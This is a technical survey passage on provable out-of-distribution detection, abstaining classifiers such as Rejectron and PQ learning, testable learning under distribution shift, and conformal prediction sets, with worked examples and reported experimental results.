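Learning the best possible detector from familiar images alone is provably impossible if the familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same image. The best decision for that image depends on how often each source produces it, which familiar examples can't reveal. Ruling out this overlap isn't enough, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples. A gap might contain rare familiar images or unfamiliar ones, and the training data can be the same in both cases.

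For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, too many for the result to help in practice. They also identify a more useful learnable case, in which unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

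Garov and Chaudhuri refined these results by relaxing the definition of success. Fang and colleagues required a single number of training examples to be enough for every possible source. Garov and Chaudhuri also considered algorithms that always finish and succeed but may need more examples for some sources than for others.

| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
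|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex with a density | yes | no |

The negative result in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The method for the second row accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close. Its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, this can take an enormous number of examples. The guarantee against misses also fails if an attacker can submit unfamiliar inputs closer than $\tau$ to a training example.

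### Certified low confidence

An attacker can also start with an unfamiliar image and change its pixels to raise its familiarity score. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) tested this attack on random noise images, which should be the easiest inputs to reject. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the attack made all 200 noise images score as more familiar than the median CIFAR-10 image. It did this against each of the three detection methods: highest softmax probability, the Mahalanobis score and outlier exposure.

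Part of the problem lies in networks built from ReLUs. Far from the training data, such a network behaves like a linear function, so the gaps between its class scores grow with distance and its confidence approaches 100 percent. Meinke and Hein's method, CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), corrects this by mixing the network's probability $q(y|x)$ with an equal probability for each of the $M$ classes:

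$$\hat p(y|x)=\frac{q(y|x)\,g_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac1M\,g_{\text{out}}(x)}{g_{\text{in}}(x)+g_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $g_{\text{in}}$ estimates how common an image is among familiar images, and $g_{\text{out}}$ estimates how common it is in a large, varied collection. Both are sums of bell-shaped curves, and the curves in $g_{\text{out}}$ are wider. Far from all the data, the narrower curves in $g_{\text{in}}$ shrink much faster, so $g_{\text{out}}$ becomes much larger than $g_{\text{in}}$ and the confidence provably approaches $1/M$.

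The same formula limits the confidence throughout a ball around a given image. For each noise image, Meinke and Hein computed a ball in which CCU's confidence can't exceed 11 percent for a ten-class problem, where the minimum is 10 percent. All their attacks on CCU inside these balls failed, as the proof implies. With CCU, classification error rose from 5.6 to 5.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3 to 25.9 percent on CIFAR-100.

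Guarantees are harder to obtain for real photographs than for noise. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that CCU's guarantees were empty for small pixel changes to real photographs. Their own method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), uses interval propagation, which carries ranges of values through a network. It computes an upper limit on the network's confidence when each pixel of an unfamiliar image may change by up to $\varepsilon$. Training lowers this limit for images from a large, varied collection.

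The last column of the table gives a lower limit on the AUROC under any attack within $\varepsilon$. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed it by replacing the confidence on each unfamiliar test image with its proven upper limit.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers and CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | ordinary | 95.5% | 0.952 | 0.111 | 0 |
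| | GOOD | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| | outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| | GOOD, easiest 80% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| | GOOD | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| Digits and letters, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | ordinary | 99.4% | 0.880 | 0.314 | 0 |
| | GOOD | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

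For house numbers, the guarantee is nearly perfect and does not reduce accuracy, whereas most certificates against small changes to familiar images do. For CIFAR-10, accuracy also holds up, but the detector gets worse at ordinary detection. The unfamiliar training images still included some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, so lowering confidence on all of them also lowered it on familiar images. Enforcing the confidence limit only on the easiest 80 percent recovers much of the loss but weakens the guarantee.

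A network trained with outlier exposure classified a CIFAR-100 image of a chimpanzee as a dog with only 15 percent confidence, but an attack within $\varepsilon=0.01$ raised this to 100 percent. The 80 percent version of GOOD guarantees that no such attack can raise its confidence above 22.7 percent. But this guarantee covers only images within $\varepsilon=0.01$ of that one. An attacker can look for another unfamiliar image on which the network is already confident, and its AUROC of 0.856 on unperturbed images implies that there are many.

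### Smoothing a detector

Both CCU and GOOD require special training. ROSS, a method by Stoica and colleagues, instead protects an existing detector by smoothing. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image, scores each for familiarity, and takes the median. If the median is high enough to suggest a familiar image, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely, because scores of unfamiliar images tend to vary more under noise. A graphics processor can handle the copies together, so the time per image rises only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

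ROSS was tested on unfamiliar images altered to look familiar, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value. Under this attack, the AUROC of the highest softmax probability fell to 0.038, and that of the energy score to 0.032. ROSS raised these to 0.527 and 0.512, and its best version reached 0.588, which is a large improvement but still not much better than guessing. The noise ROSS uses also worsens detection when images are unaltered. In one version, raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased AUROC under this attack from 0.189 to 0.543 but lowered it on unaltered images from 0.912 to 0.847.

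These figures come from attacks, not proofs. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS, at half the strength, and it worked less well than attacking the underlying score. A median over noisy copies can have a certificate like the one for randomized smoothing, but it would be useless here because an attack of 8 levels per value can move an image by more than 17 times the noise level of 0.1. At that distance, the original and altered images have almost no noisy copies in common.

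## A classifier that may abstain, with guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar images have no guaranteed error rate, and an attacker can look for the images they miss. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that an abstaining classifier can have a guarantee that holds for any inputs, even those chosen by an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. The guarantee requires the classifier to see a whole batch of inputs before it answers, and the correct labels to follow a fairly simple rule.

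### Why the learner has to see the test inputs

Even if a classifier is right on 99.9 percent of inputs from the training distribution, an attacker who finds one of its mistakes can send that input 10,000 times, and the classifier will be wrong every time. Abstention alone doesn't prevent this. A rejection rule learned only from the training data is fixed before the attack, so the attacker can search for a mistake that the rule accepts.

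Examining the whole batch at once helps because 10,000 near-copies of one input are suspicious as a group, even if each looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the Covid pandemic. A classifier trained on older scans might accept any one of these scans on its own, but a cluster of similar new scans would stand out.

They work this out for a simple kind of rule, in which inputs are numbers and the correct label is positive between two unknown limits and negative elsewhere. If the training data contain positives from 3 to 6 and negatives at 2 and 7, one limit lies between 2 and 3 and the other between 6 and 7. A classifier that rejects inputs in those two gaps never makes a mistake.

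The problem is harder if all the training examples, say 100,000 of them, are negative. The positive interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, and an attacker who knows which one can put every test input there. Without seeing the test inputs, the learner would have to reject almost every gap to be safe. With a batch of 100,000 test inputs, it can reject the gaps that contain more than 1,000 of them and label everything else negative. The positive interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, or 1 percent of the batch. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 1,000 test inputs each. Even the 100 largest gaps together would contain only about 0.8 percent of future inputs from the training distribution, so the learner rarely rejects ordinary inputs.

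### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their goal PQ learning. $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the source of the test inputs, which can be anything. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. If $f$ is the correct labelling rule, both of these probabilities must be small, with high confidence:

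$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }x\in S]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S].$$

The first is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong without abstaining. The second is the share of training-like inputs that it abstains on.

It may seem odd to limit rejections on $P$ when the classifier will be used on $Q$. But if $Q$ produces only inputs unlike any in the training data, the right response may be to reject all of them, so no method can promise few rejections on $Q$. The limit on $P$ still rules out a classifier that rejects everything, and it carries over to $Q$ to the extent that the two sources overlap:

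$$\text{rejections on }Q\;\le\;\text{rejections on }P+\text{total variation distance between }P\text{ and }Q.$$

If the classifier rejects 1 percent of inputs like the training data and the distance between the training and test distributions is 0.2, it rejects at most 21 percent of test inputs. Attackers can make it reject their own inputs but not many ordinary ones.

The error is the share of all test inputs, including the rejected ones, that the classifier answers wrongly. If a classifier rejects 98 percent of an adversarial batch and gets half of the rest wrong, its error is 1 percent. A user who receives an answer therefore can't conclude it is 99 percent likely to be right.

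### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve PQ learning with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples, and accept every input for now.
2. Among all classifiers in the class that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one, $c$, that disagrees with $h$ on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and return to step 2.
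4. Otherwise stop.

For the mail filter described earlier, $h$ might be the sender rule and $c$ the link rule, which disagree about mail from known senders that contains links. If such mail makes up more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, Rejectron rejects it. If there is less of it, Rejectron may let it through, because the error would stay within $\varepsilon$ even if all of it were misclassified. A single fraudulent message can therefore get past the filter.

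Rejectron works because the correct rule $f$ is one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were still wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the search would find $f$, or a rule that disagrees with $h$ even more, and Rejectron would continue. Each round rejects more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

Rejectron never rejects a training example, because every $c$ agrees with $h$ on all of them. The rejected region is also fairly simple, since fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ classifiers define it. A simple region that contains none of the many training examples is unlikely to contain many future inputs from the same source.

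### How many examples it takes

The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. Specifically, $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, $d$ is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three numbers but not the middle one.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives fewer errors but allows more rounds, which makes the rejected region more complicated. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the share of rejected training-like inputs is at most $d/(n\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The two are equal at

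$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, this is 1 percent. If the test inputs came from the training distribution, ordinary learning would have an error of order $d/n$, or 0.01 percent.

The constants and logarithms matter a lot here. With 95 percent confidence, the full bound for this case guarantees only that the classifier gets at most 20 percent of future test inputs wrong and rejects at most 10 percent of inputs like those it was trained on. Reducing those figures to 2 and 1 percent would take about 14 million training examples and as many test inputs. The bound for the batch is tighter, at about 6 percent each for errors and for rejections of ordinary inputs. This tighter bound holds even if the attacker sees $h$ and the training data before choosing the batch.

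Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for every class of rules. An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of input, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the training distribution. Ten of them are positive, but nobody knows which, and all other inputs are negative. About 370 of the rare kinds never appear among 100,000 training examples.

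Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly over the 1,000 rare kinds. If the learner labels the unseen kinds negative, its error is about 0.37 percent, because on average 3.7 of the unseen kinds are positive. If it rejects those 3.7 kinds instead, it rejects about 0.37 percent of training-like inputs. Rejecting half of them halves both the error and the rejection rate, so whatever share it rejects, the two add up to about 0.37 percent, or 37 times $d/n$. More unlabelled test inputs wouldn't reduce this sum.

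### An experiment with repeated letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. The better one, a small neural network, misclassified 1.3 percent of ordinary test images. They then built two test sets of 48,000 images each, half of them ordinary. For the other half of the first set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel slightly in each copy. For the other half of the second set, they used capital letters.

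For comparison, they used SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that learns what to reject from the training data alone. Its error rate was 0.81 percent on the capitals but 76.8 percent on the set with the copies. The second figure presumably covers only the copies, since the other half of the set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never got wrong. It also rejected 21 percent of ordinary letters.

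They tested a simplified relative of Rejectron against it. They trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images and rejected any image that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, this gave low error rates on both test sets while rejecting few ordinary letters. The experiment supports the argument about repeated errors, but the test is easy because thousands of near-identical copies of eight images are simple to spot. An attacker could vary them more.

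The simplified method has no guarantee either. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show how it can fail. In their example, the training inputs are two opposite points on a circle, and the test inputs include a second opposite pair. The classifiers are straight lines through the centre. The labels of the first pair don't determine those of the second, so the learner should reject the second pair. But a line through the centre always puts opposite points on opposite sides, so it can't separate one pair from the other. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by predicted class. Each part then contains one point from each pair, and a line can separate the two.

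### What the guarantee assumes

Rejectron's guarantee makes no assumption about the test inputs, but it does depend on four other conditions.

- **The labelling rule stays the same.** The guarantee covers covariate shift only. If a legislature changes which images are illegal, a detector trained under the old law loses its guarantee.
- **The rule belongs to a known, simple class.** If even the best rule in the class gets 1 percent of training and test inputs wrong, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below 3.5 percent. A newer PQ learner, described in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift (2026)*, has an error bound that multiplies the training error by a factor greater than 1.
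- **Test inputs arrive in batches.** A website can check the day's uploads overnight, but a car has to react to each camera image at once.
- **A computer can carry out the search in step 2.** Goldwasser and colleagues turn it into a training problem. They repeat each training example $n+1$ times with $h$'s label and add each accepted test input once with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this artificial dataset is the $c$ they need. But finding it is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

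Methods for inputs that arrive one at a time have weak guarantees. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions (2026)* bounds both errors and needless abstentions for linear classifiers facing an attacker who adapts. For $T$ inputs with $p$ variables, the bounds are of order $T^{3\beta}$ errors and $p^{4.67}\,T^{1-\beta}$ abstentions, where the user chooses $\beta$. With ten variables, the bounds can both be smaller than $T$ only if $T$ is at least about $10^{14}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

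### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron's search is so hard that researchers looked for an easier goal. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the algorithm accepts or rejects the whole test set instead of judging single inputs. If it accepts, it returns a classifier with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on that set. It must accept, with high probability, if the test inputs come from the training distribution.

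Any PQ learner can be used as a TDS learner. It rejects the test set if it would abstain on more than a few percent of it, and otherwise classifies everything. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient TDS learner can also be turned into an efficient PQ learner, as long as the TDS learner works for every training distribution. This direction seems much harder, since a single accept-or-reject decision on 10,000 inputs doesn't show which of them are the problem.

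If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ requirements without any abstentions. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and test inputs. For a learner that takes $m$ test inputs, Klivans and colleagues start with $m$ inputs from the training distribution, which it would accept, and replace them with test inputs one by one. Once all $m$ are test inputs, the learner is noticeably more likely to reject, so at least one replacement must change the chance of rejection by an amount of order $1/m$. Running the learner with a new input in that position and the others fixed gives a weak detector for single inputs.

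Their algorithm then combines many weak detectors to divide the space of inputs into regions, rerunning the TDS learner in each. In the end nearly every input falls into one of three kinds of region:

- The TDS learner accepts, so its classifier is safe to use there.
- Hardly any training inputs fall there, so abstaining costs little.
- Hardly any test inputs fall there, so wrong answers do little harm.

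The division can take more than $m^2$ levels, which is over a million for a TDS learner that uses 1,000 inputs. The construction is mainly useful for showing that whatever is too hard for PQ learning is also too hard for TDS learning.

### Why even simple rules are hard

One such result concerns halfspace classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold, as in credit scoring. Learning one is easy when the labels contain no errors and the training and test inputs come from the same source, but it is probably intractable when the test inputs are arbitrary.

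The argument starts with conjunctions, which are rules such as "unknown sender and link and attachment". Conjunctions are also halfspaces. If each true condition in this example counts as 1, the rule holds when the total is at least 2.5. A DNF formula joins several conjunctions with "or". Kalai and Kanade showed that a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would also yield a fast learner for DNF formulas.

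Suppose an unknown DNF formula with $s$ conjunctions labels each message positive or negative. The PQ learner receives the negative messages as training examples and the positive ones as unlabelled test inputs. At least one conjunction holds for $1/s$ or more of the positive messages and for none of the negative ones. This conjunction fits the training data and could be the correct rule, so the learner must either label positive or reject nearly all the messages that satisfy it. The learner must also accept nearly all negative messages and, if some are mixed into the test inputs, label them correctly. Positive labels and rejections together therefore pick out roughly $1/s$ of the positive messages and hardly any negative ones. This is only slightly better than guessing, but boosting, a standard technique, can combine many such weak classifiers into an accurate one.

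Leslie Valiant posed the problem of learning DNF formulas efficiently from random examples in 1984, and Klivans and colleagues still described it as open in May 2026. Evidence is growing that no efficient algorithm exists. A 2016 result derived hardness from an assumption about random logic puzzles. In November 2026, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE (2026)* derived hardness for two related classes from an assumption about noisy linear equations, a problem widely used in cryptography. One of these classes is decision trees, and any small decision tree can be rewritten as a short DNF formula. Both results rest on unproven assumptions, so the hardness of PQ and TDS learning for halfspaces remains a well-supported conjecture.

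Klivans and colleagues give a second argument for the same conclusion: TDS learning of halfspaces with error $\varepsilon$ is at least as hard as ordinary learning of rules that require about $1/\varepsilon$ halfspaces to agree. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning such rules, even with two halfspaces. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm for two halfspaces whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of variables $n$, but it still takes about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, with extra logarithmic factors in the exponent.

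Some classes are easier. Kalai and Kanade give a PQ learner for parities, which are rules that check whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1. The learner rejects any input that isn't a combination of training inputs and uses simple algebra to label the rest.

### Assumptions and queries that make it easier

Efficient TDS learners for halfspaces avoid this hardness by assuming that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution. They still assume nothing about the test inputs. But errors in the labels make them require much more computation. Earlier definitions for noisy labels allowed up to three times the error of the best halfspace, even when the training and test distributions were the same. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. For every rule in the class, the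 share of test inputs on which the learner's classifier disagrees with the rule may exceed the rule's training error by at most $\varepsilon$.

Stavropoulos proved that, for a broad family of algorithms that includes gradient descent, meeting this standard for halfspaces in $d$ variables takes time $d^{\,\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$. If the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, a problem with 100 variables and $\varepsilon=0.1$ would take $10^{20}$ steps.

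Klivans and colleagues avoid the hardness in another way, by letting the learner request the correct labels of any points it chooses before it sees the test inputs. For a halfspace through the origin, the learner draws random points in all directions, multiplies each by its label (1 or −1), and averages the results. The average is approximately perpendicular to the boundary. The learner then accepts only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the estimation error can't affect their classification. If many training inputs lie too close to the boundary, it stretches the space so that more of them are far away, and repeats the procedure on those it hasn't yet accepted.

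This method takes polynomial time for every training and test distribution. With high probability, every answer it gives is correct, which is a stronger guarantee than PQ learning requires. But for ten variables, the constants in the proof require roughly ten million queries per round. The queried points also need correct labels. A bank could get these by applying its own formula to a made-up customer, but nobody can say whether a random mixture of pixel values shows a healthy or diseased lung.

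### A price for each abstention

PQ learning limits errors and rejections separately, which is part of the reason for its $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead set a price $\alpha$ for each abstention, with a mistake costing 1. Let $V$ be the set of all rules that fit the training data, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the test inputs, and $a_i$ the probability of abstaining on $x_i$. The learner solves

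$$\min_{a}\;\max_{g\in V}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(a_i\,\alpha+(1-a_i)\,\mathbf 1[g(x_i)\neq h(x_i)]\Big),$$

where the last term is 1 if $g$ and $h$ disagree and 0 otherwise. In other words, it chooses the abstentions that minimise the highest cost it could face under any rule that fits. Everything in the formula is known, even though the correct rule isn't.

The penalty for abstaining keeps the learner from abstaining too often. Suppose that, for each of 100 test inputs, some rule in $V$ disagrees with $h$, but no single rule disagrees on more than one. A learner that abstains whenever the label is uncertain would abstain on all 100, for an average penalty of $\alpha$. Answering all of them gives an average penalty of at most 0.01. If the penalty for an abstention is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the learner should answer.

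If an attacker replaces a share $r$ of the batch, the average loss is at most $\alpha r$ plus a term of order $d/n$. With $d=10$, $n=100{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a tenth of the batch replaced, the full bound is about 0.014, so at most 1.4 percent of the answers in the batch can be wrong. Rejectron's corresponding bound was 6 percent. The lower bound for PQ learning still holds, because its example uses a test distribution almost entirely different from the training distribution, so $r$ is close to 1 and $\alpha r$ is close to $\alpha$.

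For classification, this method requires the same kind of hard search as Rejectron. For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum, Kalai and Kanade found a version that runs in polynomial time.

Using the same penalty for every abstention also doesn't reflect who is affected. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when a group is missing from the training data, as dark-skinned people were for some commercial face classifiers. The classifier might abstain mostly on that group, and collecting better data would be preferable.

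### Radii for correct answers

*Reliable Learning in Challenging Environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner with a guarantee for each prediction, so it doesn't need a batch. The learner returns a reliability radius with each prediction. If an attacker moved the input by less than this radius, the prediction is the correct label of the original input.

In the interval example with positives from 3 to 6, every rule that fits the training data labels all numbers between 3 and 6 positive. An input of 4.5 is 1.5 away from the nearest point where the rules could disagree, so the learner predicts "positive" with a radius of 1.5. At 6.5 the rules disagree, and the learner can't guarantee any answer.

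LipNeXt's certified radius guarantees only that the answer is stable. A reliability radius also guarantees that it is correct, provided that the correct rule belongs to the assumed class. If that class is flexible, the rules that fit the training data may disagree on almost every input, and the learner must then abstain on most inputs.

### Trying it with neural networks

These bounds are far too loose to be useful for neural networks, whose VC dimension is at least roughly the number of parameters. Even for an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters, reducing $\sqrt{d/n}$ to 1 percent takes about 130 million labelled examples. Developers also can't be sure of finding the network that disagrees most with $h$. If the search misses it, Rejectron may stop too early and leave errors in the accepted set.

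The idea can still be useful without the guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to programs that learn to act by imitating an expert. Its method, SeqRejectron, compares the program's choices with those of "validators", other programs that fit the same demonstrations. When a validator's choices differ too much from the program's, the program stops and the expert takes over. In theory, the number of validators needed doesn't grow with the length of the task.

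Goel and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 demonstrations per task and changed the environment. They measured how far the handovers closed the performance gap between the imitating program and the expert.

| Task | Change in the environment | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in the original environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari) | harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
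| Freeway (Atari) | harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

These results include the expert's play after the handover, so they show that the program stopped in time, not that it coped with the new environment. The program might have stopped in nearly every changed episode, which the theory allows. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because they only approximated the set of programs that fit the demonstrations.

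Rejectron's search for disagreement mattered on the walker. Validators trained to disagree with the program on unlabelled test data closed 51 percent of the gap, while validators that were retrained copies closed 16 percent. The procedure for choosing among validators mattered less. It clearly beat a random choice on the pendulum, but on the other four tasks the difference was within the noise.

SeqRejectron helped less when the change was subtle. It closed only 11 to 14 percent of the gap when the walker's motors ran at 60 percent strength or when there was wind. After a single shove at the start, it closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed looked like those in training. The method also requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the program is in use. An expert must also be able to take over at any moment.

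## Prediction sets with a stated error rate

An abstaining classifier gives one answer or none, but a doctor can often use an answer like "one of these three diagnoses". A prediction set is a list of possible answers, and its coverage is the probability that the list contains the correct one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the scores of any model into prediction sets with the coverage the user chooses. The basic method assumes that nothing changes between testing and use. Researchers have since extended it to several kinds of change, including some attacks.

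### Calibrating on 999 images

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. For an image classifier and a coverage of 90 percent, it works like this:

1. Hold back 999 labelled images from training. These are the calibration images.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the classifier did on the correct label, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold $q$.
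4. For a new image, list every label whose score is at most $q$.

If $q$ is 0.85, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A picture with probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox" gets the list "cat, dog".

The proof requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which means that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The score of the new image's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores (ignoring ties). If its rank is 900 or lower, at most 899 calibration scores are smaller, so it is at most $q$ and the correct label is on the list. If its rank is higher, at least 900 calibration scores are smaller and the label is left out. The coverage is therefore

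$$P(\text{rank}\le 900)=\frac{900}{1000}=90\%.$$

For $n$ calibration images and an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up to a whole number. Tied scores can only raise the probability that the prediction set contains the true label.

The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the classifier is. A bad classifier has the same coverage but longer lists. With random scores, each list for ImageNet would contain about 900 of the 1,000 labels.

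### What the 90 percent leaves out

The coverage is an average over images. A classifier could cover 99 percent of the easiest nine tenths of images and only 9 percent of the hardest tenth, and still have 90 percent coverage. If the hardest tenth were patients with one particular disease, their prediction sets would omit the correct label 91 percent of the time, despite the guarantee.

Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for each image. A new image almost never appears among the calibration images, so the calibration data would look the same whichever label were correct for it. To guarantee coverage for every image, a method would have to include each label at least 90 percent of the time, or about 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels on average. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call exact coverage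 for every input "far too strong" a demand.

The 90 percent is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) gives the distribution of the coverage for a fixed calibration set. With 999 images, the coverage has a standard deviation of just under 1 percentage point, so a developer with an unlucky calibration set may get 88 percent.

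An attacker does much more damage. If a tenth of the inputs come from someone who always gets the correct label left off the list, coverage falls from 90% to $0.9\times0.9=81\%$. If half the inputs are attacks, it falls to 45%. The length of the list may give no warning. If the model assigns an image of a toaster a probability of 0.98 for "cat", the list contains only "cat", which looks confident and precise.

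### Reweighting for a known shift

Under covariate shift, calibration images can still be useful if the developer knows how the inputs have changed. Suppose a tenth of a driving camera's calibration images show night scenes, and its prediction sets cover 95 percent of day images and 45 percent of night images, for an average of 90 percent. In winter, when half the images show night scenes, coverage drops to 70 percent.

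Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by giving each calibration image a weight,

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in calibration}}.$$

Night images get a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and day images $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. The threshold is now the smallest score for which the calibration images scoring at or below it hold at least 90 percent of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new image, whose score is treated as infinite. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, a shift towards harder inputs raises the threshold and a shift towards easier ones lowers it.

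If the weights are correct and labels still depend on inputs in the same way, coverage is again at least 90 percent. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with intervals around a predicted sound level instead of lists of labels. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2 percent without a shift and 82.2 percent with one. Using the true weights restored it to 90.8 percent.

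Developers rarely know the true weights, but they can estimate them by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If this classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, $p/(1-p)$ is proportional to the weight. On the wing data, estimated weights gave coverage of 91.0 percent. This was an easy case, with five input variables and a mild shift, but one of the two kinds of classifier still sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1. That makes the weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap the probability.

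Unequal weights also make the calibration set effectively smaller. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of examples at

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which is about 360 for the driving camera's 999 images. Coverage then varies more from one calibration set to another. Some guarantees for a fixed calibration set depend on the largest weight and can be much too pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one rare kind of input becomes 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. Any bound that scales with the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although by the rule of thumb it shrinks by only about a sixth.

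The method can't help with inputs that the calibration source never produces, because no calibration example can represent them. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this as a condition of the guarantee. No finite weight exists for mail with links from known senders, which never appeared in the filter's training data. If an input is very rare in calibration but possible, and it holds more than a tenth of the total weight, the threshold becomes infinite and the list contains every label, which amounts to abstaining. But this depends on having the right weight, and an attacker won't reveal the inputs needed to estimate it.

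### Correcting the threshold from feedback

If the correct answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a system can adjust to changes that nobody has described. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate of 0.1 with a number $\alpha_t$, which they update after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.1-\text{err}_t).$$

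Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. With the paper's step size of $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005.

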